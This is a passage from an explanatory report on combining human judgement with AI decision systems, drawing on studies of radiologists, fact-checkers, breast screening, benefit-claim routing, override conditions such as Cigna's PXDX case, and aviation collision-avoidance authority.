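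Results vary widely around these averages. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone and did much better with a language model, even a small one. People working with OpenAI's GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't just have been copying its answers. Perhaps a conversation helps people think in ways that a single recommendation to grant or refuse doesn't.

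The evidence on clinicians who use language models is too thin to show whether the models improve their work. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. They could combine diagnostic accuracy results from only two. Clinicians with a model were right an estimated 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the model could have made them much less accurate or much more. Across two studies, scores for diagnosis and treatment together rose by 4.9 points, but a new study's result would probably fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone. Some studies found better medical notes, but roughly 26% to 36% of the notes contained factual errors.

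### Whether feedback would help

People may need time to learn when an AI is reliable, and most experiments give them very little. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn during each study. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition where participants were told the right answer after each case.

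| | No feedback on the right answer | Feedback on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The figures are synergy in units of *g*, and the brackets show the range that probably contains the true value. Explanations were associated with gains only where people also received feedback. This makes sense because an explanation can sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, and people need to see how cases turn out before they can tell which explanations to trust.

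Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the result is tentative. Both ranges for studies with feedback include zero, and the figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they could not check for unrecorded differences. On the other hand, most studies reported only an average over all cases, which would hide improvement towards the end.

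The benefits office would struggle to give officers this sort of feedback. An officer who wrongly refuses a claimant may find out months later, if the claimant appeals, and one who wrongly pays a claimant may never find out. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is late or unreliable. Officers could get better feedback if the office also trained them on the refusals that a senior officer investigates from scratch each year. Until the office has tried this, it can't assume that its officers will learn from experience alone.

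### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists combine their own judgement with an AI's. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions, with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI saw only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible abnormality. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

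The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the gap between their estimates and those predictions shrank by about 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical histories, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a patient did not have the condition, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Someone who combines information correctly would never do worse on average for having more of it, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in combining the AI's predictions with their own information.

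Agarwal and colleagues describe one of these mistakes with a standard model of how people revise their beliefs. It works with odds, where odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 20%:

*final odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b*

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. For someone who weighs everything correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (*b*) and 0.88 for their own reading (*d*), so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, and the AI supplies separate evidence that should multiply them by 8. The correct answer is 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights, she would arrive at about 1 to 2, or 34%.

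Radiologists did worse because of *signal dependence neglect*, in which they treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Automation neglect alone could not have made them worse, because a radiologist who adjusts her judgment too little in the right direction still gains, though less than she should.

For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a certain disease, and that the AI usually gives a probability of 60% to images with a certain faint shadow. If a radiologist has noticed the shadow and the AI gives only 30%, that is a reason for her to be less suspicious. But if she treats the AI's reading as separate from her own, she will become more suspicious, because 30% is well above 10%. In the experiment, treating the two readings as separate would shift an estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases,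 seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists further from the specialists' opinion.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, a common finding that appears as a hazy area in the lung. They gave each case to the AI, a radiologist or a radiologist with the AI's prediction, choosing the option with the lowest combined cost of mistakes and radiologist time. If missing a disease costs less than about $100, the AI should read nearly every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, the most accurate division made fewer mistakes and saved $4.90 of the $10 that each reading costs.

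If radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best division would still have had the AI handle some cases alone to save time, but radiologists would have seen its prediction for all the rest. The argument for giving each X-ray to either the AI or a radiologist, but not both, therefore depends on radiologists making a mistake that training might reduce. The experiment didn't test whether longer training would help. The participants received instructions and saw 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, but they didn't spend months using the tool and learning how its cases turned out.

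Other features of the study also limit how widely the result applies. The AI was an academic model published in 2019. The researchers considered one abnormality at a time, though a radiologist normally looks for many at once. They did not preregister the model of belief revision, and they leave open whether their conclusions extend to generative AI. Still, the participants were professionals doing a task much like their normal work, and they performed about as well as the hospital radiologists who first read the images. Fewer than half (48%) improved with the AI's help, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. A manager therefore can't solve the problem by giving the AI's predictions only to senior staff.

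### Finding the point at which to hand over

There are too many ways to assign cases to the AI, a person or both for a hospital or benefits office to test them all. For decisions with two possible answers, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measure one curve and use it to predict how every arrangement would perform.

Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and suppose that it is calibrated. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when *x* is above 0.5 and false when it is below, and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people get right when they see that probability. The AI should decide alone whenever

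*the larger of x and 1 − x > V(x)*

and a person should decide the rest. The shape of the curve also shows whether people should see the exact probability or something vaguer. Detailed predictions might do harm if people stopped making an effort whenever the AI seemed sure.

The shortcut assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability, and not on the wording of the AI's message or the mix of other cases people receive.

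To test the method, the researchers had 1,501 people in the United States each judge whether 30 factual statements, based on Wikipedia entries, were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which it made without internet access. When that estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI's answer. The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, which they then tested on new participants.

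| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels (likely false, uncertain, likely true) | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
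| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements beat both the AI alone and people with the AI's help, though by small margins. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The curve's forecasts were within 1.6 points of the results for every arrangement.

People fell short for a different reason than the radiologists did. They gave roughly the right weight to the AI but far too much to their own opinions. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have added only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice,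 while amateurs overrate themselves but take advice. If so, radiologists would need training on how accurate the AI is, and amateurs on how accurate they are themselves. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it was 50%, but this reduced effort affected accuracy only modestly.

The two studies support giving the benefits officers uncertain claims without the system's recommendation. The radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, and the fact-checkers barely benefited from them. The office could still show officers the payslips and tax records the system collected, because neither experiment gives a reason to withhold facts.

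### What happens when the AI improves

In August 2026, the researchers used the same curve to predict the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation, down from 2.3. People would have to read about 35 statements to prevent one error, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone.

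These are forecasts, and they assume that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. Mistakes in the database also affect the forecasts. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 the label was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. Sol is therefore more accurate than its score indicates, and people's remaining advantage may be even smaller.

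This small advantage applies to statements that anyone can look up. An officer who can phone an employer has a better way to resolve an uncertain claim than a fact-checker with a search engine.

### Algorithms that learn when to defer

A rule based only on the AI's confidence leaves out how well people would judge the same case. Suppose the system's confidence is 70% on two claims, one from a self-employed plumber and one from a pensioner with income abroad. If officers are excellent at reading a plumber's accounts but poor at assessing foreign pensions, the office should send the plumber's claim to an officer and let the system decide the pensioner's.

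Computer scientists call the general approach *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a single model to choose among the possible answers and one further option, which is to pass the case to an expert. The training data include both the right answer and the expert's answer for each past case. The model loses marks for its own mistakes when it answers and for the expert's mistakes when it defers. In the ideal case, it defers exactly when

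*probability that the expert is right > probability that the AI's best answer is right*

Training the two choices together also lets the model specialize in claims that officers find hard. It can pass plumbers' accounts to officers, so its own accuracy on those accounts matters less.

The main difficulty is that the expert's past answers may not predict her future ones. An officer who used to see a mixture of claims will soon learn that she now sees only doubtful ones. She may become more careful or begin to suspect every claimant. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky object that existing methods of this kind ignore such changes, and they measured the resulting error in an experiment. They used people's accuracy without AI to predict their accuracy when shown one of three AI ratings. For statements rated likely false, this predicted 61% accuracy, but people were right 73% of the time. For those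 rated likely true, it predicted 74%, and the result was 78%. The researchers' own method predicted 73% and 79%.

Part of that gap exists because the older approach left out the help people got from the AI's message, so that part would matter less in an office that hides the recommendation. The need for data is harder to avoid. The benefits office would need officers' unaided decisions on thousands of claims, along with the correct answers, and would have to collect this data again whenever the law or the staff changed. An office without such records can start with the simpler confidence rule and measure officers' accuracy on the claims the rule sends them.

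### Routing in breast screening

The best evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to Lund University, which ran the trial, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI did not clear anyone by itself.

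*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading.

| | AI-supported screening | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
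| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last screening. Interval cancers are the most useful measure here because they include cancers that screening may have missed. Sensitivity is harder to interpret because it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of them would never have made the woman ill.

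The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload and a 29% increase in the number of cancers found, with no increase in false alarms, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*.

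MASAI is stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments on whether routing can work safely, because it followed real patients for two years. But it can't show whether the gain in sensitivity came from directing a second reader to the riskiest images, from the marks on the images or from both. If the marks helped, radiologists can benefit from AI assistance under some conditions, and the chest X-ray experiment's finding of no average gain doesn't always hold. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't measure synergy or show whether the remaining single readings were necessary.

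The benefits office could copy the design by assigning one officer to every claim and a second to claims with a high risk of error. This is a cautious choice for an office that is not allowed to automate decisions, and it uses staff time better than assigning two officers to every claim.

### A routing calculation

Suppose instead that the office may let the system decide some claims alone. The system gets 400 of 10,000 claims a month wrong: 1% of the 8,000 it is confident about and 16% of the 2,000 it is uncertain about. Officers working unaided get 7% of all claims wrong, as assumed earlier, and 8% of those the system is uncertain about.

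| Wrong decisions a month | System decides all | Officers decide all, unaided | System decides confident claims, officers the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 confident claims | 80 | 540 | 80 |
| 2,000 uncertain claims | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 400 | 700 | 240 |

Officers make more mistakes than the system overall, yet sending them a fifth of the claims removes 160 of its 400 errors. For any group of claims, the number of errors that people remove is

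*n × (a − h)*

where *n* is the number of claims in the group, *a* is the system's error rate on it and *h* is the officers' error rate on the same claims. If wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful payments, the office can run the same calculation with each error weighted by its cost.

The office must measure *h* on the uncertain claims, because claims that confuse the system may confuse officers too. In the fact-checking experiment, people who did not see the AI's probability were right on 68.9% of all statements but on only about 64% of those the AI was unsure of. If officers got 16% of the uncertain claims wrong, routing would take up their time without removing any errors. If they got 8% wrong, they would have to read 12 or 13 claims for each error they removed. At 20 minutes per claim, preventing a wrong decision for one household would take a little over four hours, which most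 offices would probably accept.

The office should also test whether seeing the recommendation helps officers. It could hide the recommendation on a random half of the uncertain claims and compare the results. If officers who see it get 10% wrong, the total is 280 and the office should keep it hidden. If they get 6% wrong, the total is 200 and the office should show it.

The calculation is most vulnerable to mistakes about the claims on which the system is confident. Suppose the system is wrong on 3% of these claims, perhaps because a new type of employment contract has appeared since the supplier tested it. They now produce 240 errors instead of 80, which brings the total to 400. Routing still produces fewer errors than full automation, which would produce 560. But the office believes it makes only 240 errors a month in total, and officers won't find the extra 160 because nobody reviews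 the confident claims.

To find such errors, the office has to send officers some of the claims that the rule exempts from their review. If it picks 300 of the 8,000 confident claims at random each month and investigates them fully, it should find about three errors at the 1% rate and nine at the 3% rate. If it treats seven or more errors as a warning, it would get a false alarm in about one month in thirty at the 1% rate, and would detect the 3% rate in about four months out of five.

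## What a person needs in order to override an AI system

Routing doubtful claims to an officer helps only if she can change the result when the system is wrong. Even if the software lets her replace any recommendation, she may be unable to do so in practice because the file is incomplete, she has forty claims left to clear by five o'clock, or her manager dislikes overrides.

### Conditions for a working override

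Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that the person overseeing a system must meet. *Causal power* means that she can do something that would change the outcome. *Epistemic access* means that she knows enough about the situation to tell when and how to act. *Self-control* means that she can choose that action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. *Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk. On this account, the first three also make her morally responsible for the outcome, so an overseer who lacked the power or knowledge to stop a mistake is not to blame for it.

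Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure and the duty to justify an override as circumstances that affect the four conditions. But time and freedom from penalty should be listed separately, because a manager can take either away without changing the software.

Power can be missing even where an organisation has an advisory body. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EU data protection supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The benefits office would have a pseudo-option if an officer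 could replace a refusal on her screen but an overnight update restored the refusal.

Access to the facts can fail in several ways. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask whether the relevant information is available, whether the person can detect it and whether she interprets it correctly. A payslip may be unavailable because nobody scanned it, or hard to detect because it is on page 60 of the file. An officer may also find the payslip but misread it because she doesn't know that the rules ignore holiday pay. The office would need better records for the first problem, a better screen for the second and training for the third, and telling officers to be more careful would not solve any of them.

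Lost concentration had fatal results in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US investigators also criticised Uber, because its system did too little to make sure she was watching the road. Sterz and colleagues make a similar point about jobs so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends giving overseers a stimulating task and some autonomy. In an office, one sign of lost concentration might be that approvals get faster through the afternoon even though the claims get no easier.

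A person's intentions depend on what their employer rewards as well as on their character. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without proper review because managers had set targets for the number issued. The EDPS report says that these staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system. It also describes a European Commission experiment in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

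Penalties for overriding can be informal. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Paperwork can also discourage overrides, though less strongly. If an officer has to file a report to override the system but can agree with one click, she may let a wrong recommendation stand because she doubts she could justify the change. Her office could require reasons for some approvals as well as for overrides, so that agreeing is not always easier.

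### 1.2 seconds a claim

The time condition was missing at Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said that software flagged treatments that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at a time took "all of 10 seconds."

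Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At two minutes each, it would take 10,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 30 doctors. The saving depended partly on the doctors not opening the files. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna called the coverage a gross mischaracterisation. It says that PXDX matches billing codes without AI or algorithms and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment, and the patient's doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also denies that its doctors have any incentive to refuse claims. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report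 ‘riddled with factual errors’* also reports Cigna's statement that a physician individually reviews each unmatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time.

The courts have not settled the dispute. A federal judge let part of a class action proceed in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still questioning witnesses when they filed their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August 2026, and the trial was scheduled to start in November 2027.

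The time condition applies whether or not PXDX counts as AI. The 94% figure covers claims paid without a doctor's involvement, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors looked at the other 6%. Cigna's reply gives no alternative to the 1.2-second figure. If matching codes is enough to decide a claim, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could fairly describe the process as automatic refusal with a chance to resubmit. If it isn't enough, a doctor can't find out what is missing in 1.2 seconds.

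Appeals correct few of the resulting mistakes. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. When Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, an outside reviewer did not rule in his favour until seven months after the test.

An office can check whether its officers have enough time to read their files by multiplying the number of files by the time each one takes. If a benefits file takes five minutes to read, 10,000 files a month take about 830 hours. An office that gives its officers only 400 hours a month has in effect decided to leave more than half the files unread.

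### When overriding raises accuracy

Officers who have the power, facts and time they need will still make some overrides that turn right decisions into wrong ones. Let *e* again be the system's error rate, *h* the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that officers correct) and *f* the wrongful override rate (the share of right recommendations that they overturn). Officers correct *e* × *h* of all claims and spoil (1 − *e*) × *f*, so the error rate after review is

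*e − e × h + (1 − e) × f*

This is lower than *e*, the rate without review, only if

*e × h > (1 − e) × f*

Suppose officers in the benefits office catch half of the wrong recommendations and overturn 3% of the right ones. Each month they correct 200 decisions but get 288 others wrong, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 400 to 488. Their overrides would reduce errors only if *f*, the share of right recommendations they overturn, stayed below *e* × *h* ÷ (1 − *e*), which is about 2.1%.

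| | System wrong on 4% | System wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations a month | 400 | 100 |
| Corrected, if *h* is 50% | 200 | 50 |
| Right recommendations spoiled, if *f* is 3% | 288 | 297 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 488 | 347 |
| Break-even *f* | about 2.1% | about 0.5% |

A more accurate system leaves officers fewer mistakes to correct and slightly more right answers to spoil. By the same calculation as in the broken-leg example, if the system has a 4% error rate, officers' overrides correct more mistakes than they cause only if officers are more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Here they are only about 17 times as likely.

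The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and people sometimes catch far fewer errors. If officers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the break-even *f* would be about 0.6%.

Urging officers to challenge the system more often may not help, because *h* and *f* tend to rise together. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough to act. If she acts on weaker evidence, she catches more errors but also overturns more right answers. Suppose such urging raised *h* to 70% and *f* to 6%. Officers would correct 280 wrong decisions but overturn 576 right ones. Better evidence can improve both rates. If phoning employers raised *h* to 60% and cut *f* to 1%, officers would correct 240 wrong decisions and overturn 96 right ones, leaving 256 wrong decisions.

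The verdict also depends on which mistakes officers correct and which they introduce. If each corrected error would have done *k* times as much harm as each introduced one, review reduces harm when

*k × e × h > (1 − e) × f*

With *k* equal to 2, the 200 corrections prevent as much harm as 400 introduced errors would cause. The officers introduce only 288, so they reduce harm overall even though they make the office less accurate. This holds whenever *k* is above 1.44. With the 1% system, *k* would have to be almost 6.

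A *k* of 2 is plausible if officers mostly reverse refusals, because a correct override gets money to a household that qualifies and a mistaken one pays a household that doesn't. If they mostly turn grants into refusals, *k* falls below 1 and their reviews do more harm than you would expect from the error count. The office therefore has to count overrides in each direction separately.

### More uptake, less accuracy

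*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its answers, and whether their adjustments improve the answers. In the study, 292 people in Switzerland predicted how American high-school students ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the chosen estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

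People who couldn't change the estimate chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. But it also raised the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply accepting what they saw. A human check matters most when the estimate is bad, but participants changed only 60% of the least accurate quarter, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes to those they did adjust.

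The loss of accuracy was small, and most of the participants were students rather than professionals. They could change the estimate and earned more for accurate predictions, but they had only the facts the model had already used, so they couldn't tell when a particular student had done far better than the profile suggested. The experiment is good evidence against adding a reviewer who has only the system's information, but weaker evidence about an officer who can ring an employer. Sele and Chugunova likewise say in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, that the result probably depends on the reviewer's expertise and information and on the system's reliability.

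Getting more people to use a system can justify some loss of accuracy if they would otherwise do something worse. In the experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was an equally accurate person, so choosing the algorithm did not improve accuracy. In the benefits office, officers would make 700 wrong decisions a month without the system and 488 with a system they could override. Letting them override it is therefore an improvement if they would otherwise refuse to use it, but adds 88 mistakes a month if they would use it anyway.

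### Who should have the last word

Most organisations give a person the final say by default. Aviation has moved away from this in two situations, one of them after a disaster.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose computers exchange signals between aircraft and give the pilots coordinated instructions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that the only controller on duty was moving between two workstations, and that maintenance had disabled his telephone line and the visual collision warning on his radar. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's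 copilot objected that TCAS was telling them to climb, but his commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

Investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures their airlines taught. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above those of TCAS. After the crash, ICAO (2002), the UN's aviation agency, pointed out that under international training guidance in place since 1997, pilots were supposed to follow TCAS when the two conflicted. Part of the lesson was therefore to make an existing priority clear to everyone. Under the current rule, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even against a controller's orders, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such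 an instruction, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for the priority. The controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction and may contradict it by accident. The two aircraft's instructions are coordinated, so a pilot who does the opposite of what TCAS instructs may fly into the other plane. The pilot still flies the aircraft and decides whether the exception applies. The rule gives the TCAS instruction priority over that of the controller, who may know less about the immediate danger than either crew.

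The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters goes further and moves the controls itself. It uses terrain maps and the aircraft's position to predict a crash. According to Aerospace Testing International, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it steers the aircraft away from the ground and then hands back control. High g-forces can knock pilots unconscious, leaving them unable to use an override. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots.

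Pilots initially resisted giving up final authority. According to NLR, the test team at first let the pilot override the system at any time, but extensive testing changed that attitude. The version in service acts without waiting for the pilot's permission, though Defence Blog notes that the pilot can still override it.

Its designers also limited when it uses that power. The FAA VAIL project explains that avoiding a collision ranks last of the system's three main requirements. The system does nothing unless it can confirm that there is a danger and that acting would help. Frequent false alarms would distract pilots and lead them to switch it off. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure.

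These cases have several features that a benefit claim lacks.

| | Avoiding a collision | Deciding a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Days or weeks |
| Aim | Everyone wants to avoid the crash | People disagree about how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments |
| Who has the facts | The machine measures them; a controller may be unaware and a pilot unconscious | An officer can find facts that the system lacks |
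| Cost of an unnecessary action | Usually a short detour | A household may lose its income |
| Ease of testing | Testers see at once whether the aircraft avoided the danger | A wrongful refusal may never come to light |

A short deadline doesn't justify giving a machine priority unless the other features are present. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS report describes how pilots with too little information and training struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

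The benefits office could still let its system override officers on one small decision. If a claimant's new bank account appears on a list of accounts that fraudsters have used, the system could hold the payment for a day, even if an officer has already approved it. An officer would then decide whether to release it. The aim is uncontroversial, the check needs only a list, and a false alarm delays the payment by a day.

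### Overriding one decision and stopping the system

An officer who overrides a recommendation changes the result for one claimant, while one who stops the system affects every claim, including those it would have got right. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot may need a stop button, but that staff using a tool to assess university applications may only need to be able to overrule a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

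The power to correct a single decision and the power to restrict or suspend the system often belong to different people. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. If a pattern of mistakes emerges, a committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions it gets wrong and inform the supplier. The radiologist needs evidence about only one scan, but the clinical lead needs evidence from many. If fifteen benefits officers each correct one seasonal worker's claim, none of them may realise that the system has a general problem with seasonal work, so the office should name someone to collect the overrides and look for patterns. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

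Suspending an AI system for only some cases is often better than stopping it entirely or leaving it running for all of them. Suppose a faulty update makes the system wrong on 30% of 500 seasonal workers' claims each month, while it remains wrong on 4% of the other 9,500, for a total of 530 wrong recommendations. If officers caught half of these and overturned 3% of the right ones, about 549 decisions would be wrong. Stopping the system entirely would leave 700 wrong decisions, because officers working alone get 7% wrong. If the office suspended it only for seasonal workers and accepted all its other recommendations, 415 decisions would be wrong, assuming officers also got 7% of the seasonal claims wrong.

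These figures assume that the office knows how far the fault extends. If it doesn't, stopping everything may be the safer choice, because the officers' 7% error rate is known and the system's no longer is. But the office can stop the system for long only if it has enough staff to take over. At 20 minutes a claim, 10,000 claims take about 3,300 hours, or 22 officers working 150 hours each. With only eight officers, the manager could still stop the system, but claimants would soon wait months for a decision, and she would be under pressure to restart it before anyone had found the fault.

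## How often people catch the AI's mistakes

The calculations in the last section assumed that officers catch half of the system's wrong recommendations. In experiments, catch rates have ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on the task, the people and the kind of mistake. Few of these experiments also report how often people reject right answers, which matters just as much in an office where 96% of the recommendations are right. Neither rate can be calculated from Anthropic's trial with data analysts, because both options in it were defensible.

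### Early experiments on automated aids

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task that required watching several gauges, which were always right. Some students also had an automated aid that announced events needing a response and was usually but not always right. These students missed events that the aid failed to announce (omission errors) and obeyed wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted (commission errors). Students without the aid did better at monitoring with the same gauges, so the students with the aid had the information they needed and did not use it. In a passage that *Black Box Warning* quotes, Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information or to work through everything they already have.

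Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained such errors by how people divide their attention. A person with several jobs to do shifts attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. Since the machine is usually right, nothing goes wrong, and she gives that job even less attention. They found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. A person may also look straight at a reading that contradicts the machine without taking it in. A log showing that an officer opened the payslip is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

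The aids in these early studies were not AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

### An AI that got steadily worse

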